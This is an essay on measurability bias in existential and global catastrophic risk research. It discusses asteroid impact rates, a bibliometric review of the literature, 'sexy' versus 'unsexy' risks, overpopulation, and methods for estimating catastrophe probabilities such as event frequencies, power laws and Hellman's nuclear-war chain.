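# Measurability bias in existential risk analysis: which risk factors receive attention and which are neglected

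## What measurability bias means in the analysis of existential risk

Measurability bias is the tendency to give a factor too much weight because it is easy to quantify, or too little because it is hard to quantify. Some critics say that research on human extinction and global catastrophe has this bias. They argue that it concentrates on hazards whose frequency or physical force researchers can calculate, and neglects the social and political conditions that determine how many people die. Others in the field disagree, pointing out that researchers often rank artificial intelligence first among the risks even though it has no historical record to quantify.

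Asteroid impacts show where the charge of measurability bias comes from, because astronomers can count the asteroids that pass near Earth and calculate how often one should hit. Sky surveys imply about one impact every 650,000 years for bodies at least 1 km across, according to *The steady state population of Earth's minimoons of lunar provenance* (2025). Craters on the Moon provide a check. The survey rate for Earth is 11.8 ± 1.8 times the crater rate for the Moon, which agrees within error with Earth being a target about 13.4 times as large. For asteroids over 140 m, *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025) reports a simulation of five million objects in which three hit Earth, or one impact in roughly 11,000 years. Two hits would have made it one in about 17,000 years and four hits one in about 8,000, but estimates for asteroids of this size have stayed broadly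 similar since 1958. There are even more records for smaller bodies, and *Asteroids Impacting the Solar System Planets and the Moon. II* (2026) compares several of them, including flashes on the Moon, signals from the Apollo seismometers and the low-frequency sound of fireballs in the atmosphere.

A large impact could also throw up enough dust to dim the sun and ruin harvests around the world. Crater counts can't help predict whether governments would then pool their grain, ban exports or fight over what was left. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a review for the United Nations disaster office, states that it is almost impossible to say with certainty who would be responsible for acting in a global catastrophe. There are no data on such events, and smaller disasters are the only guide.

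### Risk and its components

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of another permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a collapse from which the survivors never rebuild. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term. What counts as a loss of prospects is disputed. Cremer and Kemp object in *Democratising Risk* that definitions based on lost value tie the field to one group's values.

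A global catastrophic risk is a risk of death or severe harm on a global scale, whether or not people later recover. Sundaram and Mani list several thresholds that writers have used: ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars of losses (Bostrom and Ćirković), 10% of the world's population (the Global Challenges Foundation, in 2016), and 25% together with severe disruption of systems such as food supply (Kemp and colleagues, in 2022). The influenza pandemic of 1918 may have killed as many as 100 million people, about 5.4% of those then alive, which would meet the ten-million threshold but not the 10% one.

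Sundaram and Mani call the 10% figure arbitrary. They find Baum and Handoh's 2014 definition more meaningful. It defines a global catastrophe as an event that exceeds the resilience of the global human system. That definition contains no number, and the field has instead adopted the 10% figure as shorthand. This could be a small case of measurability bias, or people may find a simple test of size more convenient.

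None of these definitions covers how a catastrophe comes about. To explain this, disaster researchers divide risk into components. Nathaniel Cooke has summarised their approach for the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out, using evidence and argument, how to do the most good with given resources. In the asteroid case, the components are as follows.

- The **hazard** is the event or process that can do harm: the asteroid, with its blast and its dust.
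- **Exposure** is the people and systems that the hazard can reach. A small asteroid exposes one region, while dust that dims the sun exposes farms on every continent.
- **Vulnerability** is whatever makes those people and systems likely to be harmed, such as thin food reserves or dependence on grain from a few exporters.
- **Response** is what people do before, during and after the event. They may deflect the asteroid or ration food, and they may also make things worse, for instance by hoarding.

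Cooke also lists adaptive capacity, the skills and resources people can draw on, which is seen largely in how well they respond. Two other terms describe conditions broader than a single hazard. A risk factor raises existential risk without directly causing a catastrophe. War between great powers is an example, because countries at war would be less likely to cooperate on deflecting an asteroid. Systemic risk is the risk that a disruption spreads through connected systems and makes them fail together. For example, a failed harvest can lead to export bans, which then cause unrest in countries that previously had food.

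Researchers sometimes write risk as a formula, with hazard multiplied by exposure, vulnerability and so on. Cooke warns against plugging numbers into it, because the components overlap. A full granary lowers vulnerability before a famine and is part of the response during it, so the formula could count it twice. The components also affect one another. When one country responds by banning food exports, its customers become more vulnerable. Multiplication also assumes that doubling one component always doubles the risk, but a country with a year's grain in store may lose nobody in the first bad harvest and a great many people in the second. And if an analyst multiplies a good estimate of the impact rate by a guess about vulnerability, the result is no better than the guess, however exact it looks.

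### Where the idea comes from

The worry about measurement is older than the study of existential risk. The streetlight effect is the mistake of looking where it is easiest to search. It is named after a joke about a drunk who looks for his keys under a street lamp because the light is better there, although he dropped them somewhere else. The McNamara fallacy is the mistake of treating a partial measure as a complete one. It is named after Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary for much of the Vietnam War, who judged progress partly by counts of enemy dead and, according to his critics, discounted what he could not count, such as the other side's will to go on fighting. Researchers can make either mistake without the other.

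In *Effective Altruism and Its Critics* (2017), the philosopher Iason Gabriel sorted complaints about the effective altruism movement's methods into three kinds. One of these is *observational bias*, a preference for what people can readily verify. Randomised controlled trials, which assign an intervention to some people or villages by chance and compare them with the rest, suit the treatment of parasitic worms but not a national political campaign. Gabriel noted that all but one of the top charities recommended by two of the movement's evaluators worked on neglected tropical diseases, where trials were plentiful.

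*Quantification bias* comes from the unit used to measure benefits. In their early years, effective altruists relied heavily on the disability-adjusted life year, a measure of health lost to illness and early death. Gabriel imagines a donor choosing between two national plans against HIV. One spends everything on condoms, and the other keeps 10% for drugs for people who already have the virus. The condom plan saves more lives, but most of the affected governments and populations have rejected plans that leave the sick untreated. Gabriel suggests that one reason is that people value the hope of treatment, which the calculation leaves out.

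His last complaint is *instrumental bias*, a neglect of politics and social process. Contractors may build a village a better water system than the villagers could, but villagers who build their own may look after it for longer and learn skills they can use again. An evaluator who visits on the day the system is finished will see neither benefit. Gabriel was collecting objections more than arguing a case against the movement, and he concluded that many of the problems were fixable and that the movement deserved support.

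In *Effective altruism*, Halstead, Schubert and colleagues (2017) replied that the criticisms mostly assume a movement of utilitarians, global health charities and randomised trials, when the real one is much broader. MacAskill (2019) made the same reply in *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, with existential risk as an example. He wrote that no trial could establish the probability of human extinction over the next two centuries, and that effective altruists work on the problem anyway. He cited grants by the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder close to the movement. In 2017 it spent $43 million, or 15% of its total, on risks from advanced AI and $28 million on biosecurity and pandemics, compared with $118 million on global health and development.

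The grants are good evidence against a blanket preference for the measurable, but they don't show what happens after a funder has chosen a hazard. A funder can choose AI because of an argument and then pay mainly for work on the parts of the problem that produce a score. In an online discussion of Halstead and colleagues, one reader argued that when the value of political change is extremely uncertain, a well-tested health charity will usually rank higher. The grants are weaker evidence against this version of Gabriel's objection.

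The bias may instead run the other way. titotal (2026), in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, applies the optimizer's curse to rankings of causes. If someone estimates the value of many causes, each with some random error, and picks the one with the highest estimate, the error for that cause is likely to be large and favourable. Large errors are most common where the evidence is poorest, so ranking by estimated value can favour the causes that are hardest to measure.

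A preference for measurement may be justified. *measurability is doubly important in animal advocacy* (2025) defends it on the grounds that charities differ a hundredfold in effectiveness and that intuition predicts their performance badly. Measurement deserves trust when it exposes such failures of intuition, but people also trust numbers without good reason. According to *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, people tend to regard a quantified estimate of risk as more valid than a qualitative one because probabilities usually come from some grounded method, and they may do so even when an estimate has no such method behind it.

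### Three different claims

Critics who say that existential risk analysis suffers from measurability bias often conflate three claims, each of which needs its own evidence. The claims are that the bias affects which hazards people study, which components of a hazard they study, and which outcomes they count.

The claim about hazards would gain support if the better measured of two equally important hazards regularly got more research and money. This is hard to test, because it requires judging the importance of both hazards by a method that does not itself favour the measurable one. Heavy attention to a badly measured hazard, such as AI, counts against the claim. *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats* (Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) observes that existing research typically focuses on discrete "knock out" events, including asteroids, supervolcanoes, pandemics, physics experiments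 and artificial superintelligence. This list also counts against the claim, because it includes superintelligence, for which nobody has a rate, alongside asteroids, for which astronomers have one. Each item is a single dramatic event, close to what the philosopher Karin Kuhlemann calls a "sexy" risk, and drama may explain the list better than measurability does.

The claim about components is consistent with the example of AI, since it concerns how researchers study a hazard after choosing it. If the claim is right, they will study the physical or technical event closely and say little about vulnerability and response, even where those decide the outcome. Cooke believes this happens in effective altruism, but admits that an absence of sophisticated reasoning is difficult to cite. There is some reason to think the neglected components matter. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh point to research on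 mass extinctions which suggests that ecological communities must already have lost resilience before an asteroid strike or massive volcanism could destroy them.

Evidence that researchers neglect vulnerability would not be enough to show measurability bias. Parts of vulnerability are quite easy to measure, since governments publish figures on grain stocks and food imports. If researchers ignore those parts too, the difficulty of measurement cannot be the reason. The claim of bias would also fail if researchers covered hard-to-measure responses at length by other means, such as scenarios or expert judgement.

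The claim about outcomes is that analysts count deaths or dollars and leave out harms such as the loss of political freedom. The evidence to look for is a ranking that changes when the analyst counts something else. Eisenberg and Alderson (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Quantitative Vulnerability Analysis for Engineering Systems*, give an example from a power grid. The grid has a 10% chance of a moderate blackout, which costs 15 megawatt-hours of supply, and a 1% chance of a severe one, which costs 1,000. Engineers can prevent one or the other. Here is how the two options compare:

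| | Expected loss of supply (MWh) | Chance of a blackout over 10 MWh |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 11.5 | 11% |
| Prevent the moderate blackout | 10.0 | 1% |
| Prevent the severe blackout | 1.5 | 10% |

An engineer who minimises expected loss prevents the severe blackout, while one who minimises the chance of failure prevents the moderate one. If the threshold for a failure rises above 15 megawatt-hours, both prevent the severe blackout. The example has no missing data, so better measurement would not settle the disagreement. A threshold of 10% of the world's population similarly puts a disaster that kills 9% of humanity in the same class as one that kills nobody.

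### Why neglect does not prove bias

A factor may get little attention because it matters little. MacAskill gives this kind of explanation for why effective altruists don't prioritize a proposed international law against buying natural resources from dictators: a campaign for it has almost no chance of success and would take decades to have an effect. This explanation is simpler than blaming their way of thinking, as a critic could.

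Another field may already study a neglected factor. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh note that separate research communities exist for particular global risks and for disaster response and resilience. An apparent gap in knowledge may then be only a division of labour, but it can still distort a conclusion if the people who estimate existential risk do not read the other field's work.

The interests of founders and funders can also shape a field. Sundaram and Mani, following a history by Beard and Torres, trace existential risk studies back to "concerned scientists", including physicists worried about the atomic bomb. These scientists tended to start from a discrete event and work out its consequences. Later philosophers brought in utilitarian and transhumanist ideas, and Bostrom even counted ageing as a global catastrophic risk. People who start from their own expertise or from a philosophical outlook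 will leave things out for reasons unrelated to measurement.

The same four questions therefore apply to every suspected case of the bias:

1. What did the researchers measure?
2. What did they omit?
3. Would including it change the conclusion?
4. What else could explain the omission?

In the asteroid case, astronomers measured how often impacts occur but omitted how governments would behave in the famine afterwards, such as whether they would ban food exports. Including the famine would not change the impact rate, but it could greatly change the estimated number of deaths, and with it the case for spending on food reserves as well as telescopes. Astronomers aren't expected to model government policy, so their omission is reasonable. Bias may enter later, when someone comparing existential risks treats the astronomers' impact rate as a measure of the whole risk.

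## What the research literature covers and leaves out

*The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) is the first systematic count of research on existential and global catastrophic risk. It is a bibliometric review, meaning a study of publications through their authors, dates and reference lists. In July 2024, the team searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of academic work, for every document containing the phrase "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk", and found 3,437. The results show what researchers write about under those two terms, so we can use them to roughly test the claim that measurable hazards get more attention.

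### How the review sorted the documents

Jehn and colleagues grouped the documents by bibliographic coupling, which treats two papers as similar if they cite many of the same works, even if neither cites the other. A few works, such as Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risk, are cited so often that sharing them reveals little about a paper's topic. The reviewers therefore divided the weight of each shared reference by the number of documents in the dataset that cite it. A shared reference that 200 documents cite adds 1/200 to the link between two papers, while one that only those two papers cite adds 1/2. The reviewers then used the program VOSviewer to look for clusters of strongly linked documents.

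About half of the documents shared too few references with the rest to join the main network, in some cases because OpenAlex had incomplete reference lists for them. The reviewers, all experienced in the field, read titles and abstracts from the remaining clusters and voted to remove eight on other subjects, such as the "existential risk" that an illness poses to a patient. They later dropped three small clusters with hardly any relevant documents. This left ten clusters and 1,105 documents, about a third of the original number. A referee of the preprint, *The State of Global Catastrophic Risk Research* by Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2024), thought the method was solid but warned that another team would probably not get exactly the same result, because it would make its own judgements about what to keep.

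| Cluster | Main subjects |
|---|---|
| Foundations | Definitions, types of risk, duties to future generations, ways to estimate probabilities |
| Artificial intelligence | Loss of human control, arms races, near-term harms, the moral status of digital minds |
| Climate change | Routes from warming to catastrophe, security, dangers of emergency responses |
| Governance | Basic concepts, global institutions, solar geoengineering (reflecting sunlight to cool the planet) |
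| Pandemics | Past outbreaks, COVID-19, diseases that pass from animals to people |
| Transhumanism | Whether enhancing human bodies or morals would raise or lower the risk |
| Global resilience and food security | Feeding people after a disaster that dims the sun or destroys infrastructure |
| Risk management and mitigation | Connected crises, lessons from past disasters |
| Reasoning and risk | Mental biases in judging catastrophes, risks from technology |
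| Emerging biotechnologies, emerging futures | Synthetic biology and its possible uses and misuses |

AI is the largest topic, with around a quarter of the publications in a typical year, and climate change is a close second. The literature grew from about 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. Foundations and Governance dominated the first decade of the century. The proportions have been fairly stable since then, although Governance's share has steadily shrunk and the food cluster appeared only in 2015. In 2020 the total fell, which did not happen in science generally, while the Pandemics cluster grew. Jehn and colleagues suggest that researchers put other catastrophes aside to work on COVID-19. If so, events can shift researchers' attention quite quickly, regardless of what data are available.

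A narrow group of people writes this literature. Authors in the United States and the United Kingdom contribute around 60% of it, and very few authors live outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Both search terms are English, so the count may exaggerate this concentration. Judging by first names, about 75% of authors are men, as are all ten of the most prolific. The share of men is 85% in the food cluster and closest to half in pandemics and biotechnology.

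Seth Baum and David Denkenberger have published the most documents. A small group of people wrote most of the work in two clusters, Foundations and food security. Many of the most prolific authors belong to a few organisations, including the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), where Jehn himself works. A topic can therefore have its own cluster because one institute decided to study it.

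### Topics without a cluster

There is no cluster for nuclear war, ecosystem collapse, or asteroids and comets, although researchers have studied nuclear war for about as long as human-caused climate change. Jehn and colleagues call ecosystem collapse "surprisingly under-researched" for something so widely discussed elsewhere. They found no document that explicitly examined conflict between great powers as a global catastrophic risk.

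These gaps come partly from the search, which covered only papers that mention global catastrophic or existential risk. A paper on war, institutions or poverty that mentions neither is left out, however much it bears on human survival. For the same reason, the review excludes a paper Jehn himself co-wrote on growing seaweed to feed people after a nuclear war. The search also missed work at the University of Helsinki on worldwide food shocks, and most climate modelling of nuclear winter, the cooling that soot from burning cities could cause.

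AI research is undercounted for a different reason. Researchers post much of the technical work on websites such as the AI Alignment Forum, which academic catalogues do not cover. The search also overcounted, because it included documents that use "existential risk" loosely to mean anything very bad. Most documents in the Pandemics cluster use the term this way, and only two in the Climate change cluster examine what an existential risk from climate change would be. The relative sizes of the clusters are therefore approximate.

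So the review can't show that scholars neglect war. It gives better evidence on whether existential risk researchers read the scholarship on war. If many existential risk papers drew on the nuclear literature, they would share references and should form their own cluster. The review found no such cluster, and Jehn and colleagues report that most nuclear war research has no bibliographic connection to existential risk research. This is some evidence that the division of labour between the two fields leaves a gap.

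### Whether attention follows the data

If measurability determined which hazards researchers study, the hazards with the best records should have the most papers. The table compares the quality of records with the number of papers for the main hazards.

| Hazard | Records available | Place in the review |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroids and comets | Sky surveys and craters give an impact rate | No cluster |
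| Volcanic eruptions | Geological deposits and historical eruptions | Part of the food security cluster |
| Climate change | Long temperature records and detailed models | Second-largest cluster |
| Pandemics | Many past outbreaks | Own cluster |
| Nuclear war | Counts of warheads, two cities bombed in 1945, no exchange between nuclear powers | No cluster |
| Ecosystem collapse | Many local surveys, no global collapse in recorded history | No cluster |
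| Artificial intelligence | No past catastrophe | Largest cluster |

Climate change and pandemics fit the prediction, but the top and bottom rows contradict it. Astronomers can calculate the impact rate better than anyone can calculate the chance of an AI catastrophe, yet AI has the most papers and asteroids have no cluster. Jehn and colleagues attribute the lack of asteroid papers partly to research showing that a large impact is quite unlikely any time soon. Good measurement may therefore have reduced attention to asteroids by settling how likely an impact is. They add that the dust from an impact would affect people much as a supervolcano or a nuclear winter would, so work on those hazards covers part of the subject. Although the comparison includes only seven hazards and the search misses most astronomy papers, it gives little support to the claim that measurability decides which hazards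 researchers study.

Disputes about vulnerability and response are harder to settle from the clusters, because the reviewers did not sort documents by component of risk. The literature is also less balanced than the cluster names suggest. Only four of the ten clusters are named after a hazard or a hazardous technology, and others deal with governance, food and crisis management. But the most common subject in the Governance cluster is solar geoengineering, and only a few articles there discuss how to govern catastrophic risks globally. International governance is the smallest theme in the Climate change cluster. The food cluster has many papers on making protein from microbes, synthesising food chemically and getting nutrition from leaves.

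Few studies examine how societies behave in a catastrophe. The review by Jehn and colleagues places this work among its miscellaneous themes, outside the ten clusters. It mentions one survey of past famines, wars and plagues, by Haldon and colleagues (2020), which concluded that societies mostly responded on a small scale, treating symptoms in the interest of elites. This matters when planning for the famine after an asteroid impact, because if elites would keep the food, a cheap way to make protein may save fewer people than its inventors expect.

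Measurability bias in the study of components would produce this pattern, since an engineer can put a price on a kilogram of microbial protein but nobody can put one on a government's willingness to share it. A cluster in which a few people wrote most of the papers, many of them on food technology, could also produce it. The count of papers can't distinguish between the two explanations.

Lists of catastrophes show a similar preference. *What could go wrong?*, a survey of such lists on a blog about societal collapse, describes one that Sepasspour compiled in 2023 from 31 books and 7 reports. It contains the eight global catastrophic risks that writers mention most often: AI, biotechnology, climate change, ecological collapse, near-Earth objects, nuclear weapons, pandemics and supervolcanoes. None is a failure of politics, economics or law, although a nuclear war would presumably begin with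 one. In 2024, Tähtinen and colleagues used 1,714 documents and 54 interviews to compile a broader list of 153 possible crises of any kind. They classed 65 of them as political, economic or legal.

Many of the 65 are easy to measure. Governments and central banks publish figures on inflation, unemployment and public debt, so difficulty of measurement can't explain why such things are missing from the list of eight. Hyperinflation would not by itself kill a tenth of humanity, but it could still matter as a risk factor by leaving a government too weak to cope with a pandemic or a bad harvest. It seems to be left out because people list separate catastrophes, and such a list has no natural place for it.

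### "Sexy" and "unsexy" risks

Kuhlemann's idea of a "sexy" risk, mentioned earlier, offers an explanation of attention that does not depend on the availability of data. *Complexity, creeping normalcy and conceit* (Kuhlemann, 2019) distinguishes sexy from unsexy catastrophic risks by three features. A sexy risk is epistemically neat, which means it is a fairly well-bounded problem with obvious specialists to study it. It also arrives suddenly, and technology plays a large part in causing or solving it. An unsexy risk is messy and cuts across many subjects, builds up gradually, and results from how ordinary people behave.

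Neatness in this sense is different from measurability. The idea that a superintelligent machine might escape control is neat, and a philosopher or computer scientist can analyse it at length without data. Soil loss is messy even though scientists can measure it field by field. The typology can therefore explain the interest in AI, but measurability bias can't.

Kuhlemann argued in a 2018 talk, published as *Sexy vs Unsexy catastrophic risks* (2019), that "sexy" risks get more resources and attention, while people neglect "unsexy" ones, play them down or relabel them as some other problem. She attributed this to the complexity and slow "creep" of unsexy risks and to the way both kinds of risk trigger human biases. She thought some of the neglected risks may be more urgent than the famous ones.

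The clusters give her theory mixed support. The attention given to AI and ecosystem collapse fits it. Climate change does not, because it builds up slowly and has messy causes in everyday behaviour, yet it is the second-largest topic. Nuclear war and asteroid impacts don't fit either, since both are sudden and technical, or at least have technical remedies, but neither has a cluster. Other fields do study those two under other names, but that could also explain the lack of a cluster on ecosystem collapse. Her point about relabelling also makes the theory very hard to refute, because a large literature on an unsexy risk could count as relabelling.

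### Overpopulation

Kuhlemann's main example is overpopulation, which she considers the most unsexy and pervasive global catastrophic risk. She treats it as a "pattern of risking", meaning something people keep doing that raises many dangers at once. More people need more food, land and energy, which adds to climate change, the loss of wild habitats and the strain on governments. Each birth is a private decision and does no visible harm, so the combined effect is easy to ignore. She blames the neglect on complexity, cognitive biases and a failure of imagination that comes from hubris.

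Difficulty of measurement cannot explain the neglect of population as a risk factor, because population is among the best-measured quantities in social science, with censuses, birth registers and projections for nearly every country. It is difficult, however, to estimate how the number of people affects the probability of a catastrophe.

Current projections also suggest a more limited danger than the word "overpopulation" implies. In 2024 the United Nations projected that the world's population would rise from 8.2 billion to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then slowly decline. Women were having an average of about 2.3 children, down from 3.3 in 1990. A population needs roughly 2.1 to replace itself in the long run, and more than half of all countries were already below that. Projections so far ahead could be wrong by a billion or more, but an analyst who expects endless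 growth now has to explain why fertility would rise again.

Kuhlemann could fairly answer that a population peak doesn't remove the problem. The United Nations still projects growth of 2.1 billion people before the peak, about a quarter of the 2024 population, and if humanity already uses more than the planet can renew, slower growth only slows the damage. But the damage also depends on how much people consume and how they produce it. A billion people burning coal strain the climate far more than a billion using solar power, so population size is a poor guide to the risk. Population policy also acts slowly, because today's children will grow up and have children even if families become smaller.

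Someone worried about catastrophe this century therefore has ordinary reasons to work on energy, farming or pandemics rather than overpopulation. Much of the harm that Kuhlemann describes already appears in the literature on climate and food, so a separate entry for overpopulation would count it twice. Researchers and donors probably still avoid the subject to some extent because of past campaigns like the one in India, where the government sterilised millions of people in the mid-1970s, many of them under pressure. On the whole, though, the neglect of overpopulation seems to reflect judgement more than bias.

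### Disciplines, founders and funders

A topic may be missing from the existential risk literature because another discipline was already studying it. Jehn and colleagues think this explains the absence of nuclear war and perhaps of ecosystem collapse, since both had large research communities before anyone coined "existential risk". Catastrophes that people began to discuss seriously only in the last two decades, such as those from AI, had no established research community, so they were more likely to be studied within the existential risk field. Discussions at the United Nations fit this account. According to *What could go wrong?*, Boyd and Wilson searched UN documents in 2020 and found that nuclear war made up 69% of explicit mentions of existential threats, while AI and synthetic biology were rare or absent. The UN already had bodies for nuclear disarmament, so diplomats had a place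 to discuss nuclear war.

Climate change and pandemics fit this explanation poorly. Both have old and very large disciplines behind them, yet both have clusters. Loose use of the phrase "existential risk" may explain part of the clusters' size, but probably not all of it. The reviewers believe that most of the climate change documents come from people in the existential risk field who became interested in the climate.

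The founders' interests may also explain which topics receive attention. Many early researchers cared about advanced AI, and papers in the Foundations cluster share many references with those in the Artificial intelligence cluster. The Transhumanism cluster is better evidence, because neither measurability nor the absence of another discipline would predict a cluster on the moral enhancement of human beings. The cluster has little direct bearing on understanding or managing catastrophes, and Jehn and colleagues trace its presence partly to the transhumanist connections of early figures such as Bostrom.

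One referee of the preprint objected that the focus on AI does not come from the field's origins. Bostrom's 2002 paper has a single paragraph on AI, and the 2008 book that popularised "global catastrophic risk" has one chapter on it and much more on natural and nuclear risks. The referee thought AI became prominent later, as people studied the subject further. In the final version, the reviewers conceded that the 2002 paper mentions AI only in passing, but maintained that much of the early work under the new name gave it major attention. Both accounts could be true if the founders turned to AI after writing their first texts and the field followed them. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* has more citations than either the 2002 paper or the 2008 book. It is still unclear whether readers followed Bostrom because of his standing, which would be a distortion, or because his arguments persuaded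 them.

Funding could produce the same pattern. In the 2017 grants that MacAskill cited, Open Philanthropy spent about one and a half times as much on AI as on biosecurity and pandemics, several years before AI chatbots became popular. One funder's grants from that year are weak evidence of how philanthropists divide their money today. Open Philanthropy also paid for the bibliometric review, which recommends more research on subjects other than AI, so it has not funded only people who share its priorities.

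Funding both follows attention and drives it, and counting grants and papers will not show which came first. Funding's effect on attention is easier to see where a topic depends on very few people. In 2025 ALLFED appealed for $800,000 to avoid cutting its programmes, while researchers on other catastrophic risks complained that donors had moved their money to AI. Since a small group wrote most of the food security cluster, losing one organisation could shrink a branch of the literature even if neither the risk of famine nor the quality of the data changed.

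## Published probability estimates, hazard by hazard

Tonn and Stiefel (2013) concluded that none of the estimates of human extinction then available came from a rigorous method suited to the purpose. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) later collected 67 quantified claims about 13 kinds of hazard and evaluated the methods behind them. They considered how likely each event is, but not how severe it would be. Some of the claims are about human extinction and others are about a very large eruption or four degrees of warming, so the probabilities can't be used to rank existential risks.

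### Which hazards have estimates

Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, published an earlier version of the list. It has 32 claims, with a note on how each author arrived at the number. Several claims mix methods, but sorting them by the main one gives roughly this count:

| Hazard | Claims | Past events | Chains and fault trees | Scientific models | Opinion |
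|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 7 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Nuclear war | 5 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Asteroid impact | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Pandemic pathogens | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Artificial intelligence | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Supervolcanoes | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Bioweapons | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ecological catastrophe, synthetic biology, nanotechnology, unknown risks | 1 each | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
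| **Total** | **32** | **6** | **5** | **5** | **16** |

Sixteen of the claims, or half, rest on opinion, and ten of those come from Pamlin and Armstrong's 2015 report for the Global Challenges Foundation. Without that report, the four hazards in the last row would have no estimate. The 2020 list also covers solar storms, exploding stars and particle accelerators, whose risks researchers mostly estimated from event frequencies. Even so, 45% of the list's sources relied at least partly on opinion, including every source on AI.

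The availability of data seems to influence researchers' choice of method more than whether they produce a number. AI has no frequency-based estimate, but it has more probability claims than supervolcanoes, which have a geological record.

The 2018 list has no headings for social conditions and no estimates of the chance that governments stop cooperating, world trade breaks down or large states fail. Beard and colleagues acknowledge the problem, noting that a global catastrophe tends to combine a triggering event, a collapse that spreads it and a failure to limit the damage, whereas most studies consider one threat at a time.

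Social conditions enter some of the estimates indirectly. For most hazards, Pamlin and Armstrong gave one probability for an event that could set off the collapse of civilisation, and another for a collapse without recovery or the death of everyone. The ratio between the two is in effect an estimate of how vulnerable societies are and how well they would respond. For nuclear war, the probabilities are 5% and 0.005% over a century, which implies that one such war in 1,000 would lead to the worse outcome. The same calculation gives one in 77 for asteroids and one in 50,000 for pandemics. Pamlin and Armstrong had no transparent method for their probabilities, according to Beard and colleagues, so readers can't tell why the worse outcome should be about 650 times as likely after an asteroid impact that could set off a collapse as after a pandemic that could do so.

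### Event frequencies

The simplest method is to count past events and divide by the number of years. Day and colleagues counted about ten influenza pandemics in 250 years, which gives 4% a year. They called this "anecdotal evidence". For eruptions, the count comes from geological deposits, which volcanologists can interpret differently. Existential risk researchers widely cite one estimate of how often supervolcanic eruptions occur that is higher than most others and that volcanologists often consider pessimistic.

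Estimating a hazard's probability from its past frequency requires repeated events and a world that stays roughly the same. David Manheim, who has studied estimates of natural pandemics, pointed out that global travel, crowded megacities and factory farms may have made the historical rate too low. Better medicine could have the opposite effect. Past frequency also can't cover unprecedented events, and it doesn't measure the consequences of an event. For example, a count of ten pandemics in 250 years can't be used to estimate whether food supplies would hold up in a much worse one.

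### From small events to large ones

If small disasters are common and huge ones have never happened, an analyst can fit a curve to the small ones and extend it. Millett and Snyder-Beattie did this in 2017 for terrorist attacks with biological and chemical weapons. They assumed that deaths follow a power law, which means that multiplying the number of deaths by a given factor always divides the probability by the same amount. The result that Rowe and Beard report corresponds to a simple formula:

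Chance that an attack kills at least *x* people = 1/√*x*

Under this formula, an attack has a one in ten chance of killing at least 100 people and about a one in 71,000 chance of killing at least five billion. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that there would be one attack a year and that one in ten attacks killing at least five billion people would eventually lead to extinction. This gives an annual extinction risk of about one in 700,000.

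The estimate depends heavily on the shape of the curve. Using a power of 0.6 instead of 0.5 (the square root) would make the estimated risk about nine times smaller. Other analysts have used different curves, such as an exponential distribution for influenza deaths, which makes very large events far rarer. Records of attacks that killed tens of people can't show which curve holds at five billion deaths.

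In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal objects that the data are mostly unreliable on the scale that matters. A similar analysis of deaths caused by AI would have too few cases to show a trend. Any number it did produce would probably be very low and would describe current technology, whereas people worry about future systems.

Extrapolation leaves out whatever changes with scale. A country can send help to one poisoned city but not to every city at once. But governments might close borders in a global outbreak when they wouldn't for a local one. The terrorism estimate covers all such effects with a single assumption, unsupported by any data, that one in ten of the largest attacks leads to extinction.

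### Chains of probabilities

An analyst can also break an unprecedented event into steps and multiply the probability of each step, given that the previous one has happened. In 2008 Martin Hellman, an electrical engineer, did this for a nuclear war that grows out of a confrontation like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. His chain has four steps:

1. Something happens that could start such a crisis. Hellman counted three cases in 50 years, or 6% a year.
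2. It turns into a full crisis. One of the three did.
3. Someone uses a nuclear weapon during the crisis. He gave this 10% to 50%.
4. That use leads to full-scale nuclear war. He gave this 10% to 50% as well.

Multiplying the estimates for the four steps gives between 0.02% and 0.5% a year. The first two estimates come from history, and the last two come from the personal estimates of people involved in the 1962 crisis, including President Kennedy and Robert McNamara. Some participants had put the third step as low as 1%, but Hellman raised the minimum to 10% because they made their estimates before the West learned about Soviet battlefield nuclear weapons.

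Hellman didn't count the Berlin crisis of 1961 or the Yom Kippur War of 1973 as possible starting events, because he wanted to avoid seeming alarmist. Including both would bring the total to five, which would raise the annual probability of a starting event to 10% but lower the probability that one becomes a crisis to one in five. The product would still be one crisis in 50 years. It would double only if he treated one of the two added events as a full crisis.

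When an estimate is made by multiplying the probabilities of several steps, the errors can compound. Suppose there are four steps and the best guess for each is 10%, so the product is one in 10,000. If each guess could be three times too high or too low, the product could be off by a factor of 81 (3 × 3 × 3 × 3), and the true figure could be anywhere from one in 810,000 to about one in 123. Beard and colleagues caution that multiplying the ranges this way overstates the uncertainty, because several guesses are unlikely to be at their extremes together. If the four errors are independent, the margin is about a factor of nine. But an analyst who has too much faith in political leaders may be too optimistic at every step, and then the error could approach a factor of 81.

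A chain of events can include political decisions, as Hellman's does, but it needs a definite sequence and excludes every other route to the same result. A slow loss of trust between two governments is also hard to include, because it isn't a step in the chain and may make every step more likely.

### Fault trees

A fault tree covers several routes to a disaster at once by working backwards from it through the combinations of failures that could cause it. The analyst multiplies the probabilities when several failures must happen together and, if the probabilities are small, adds them when any one failure is enough. Engineers developed the technique for complex systems whose parts they knew well.

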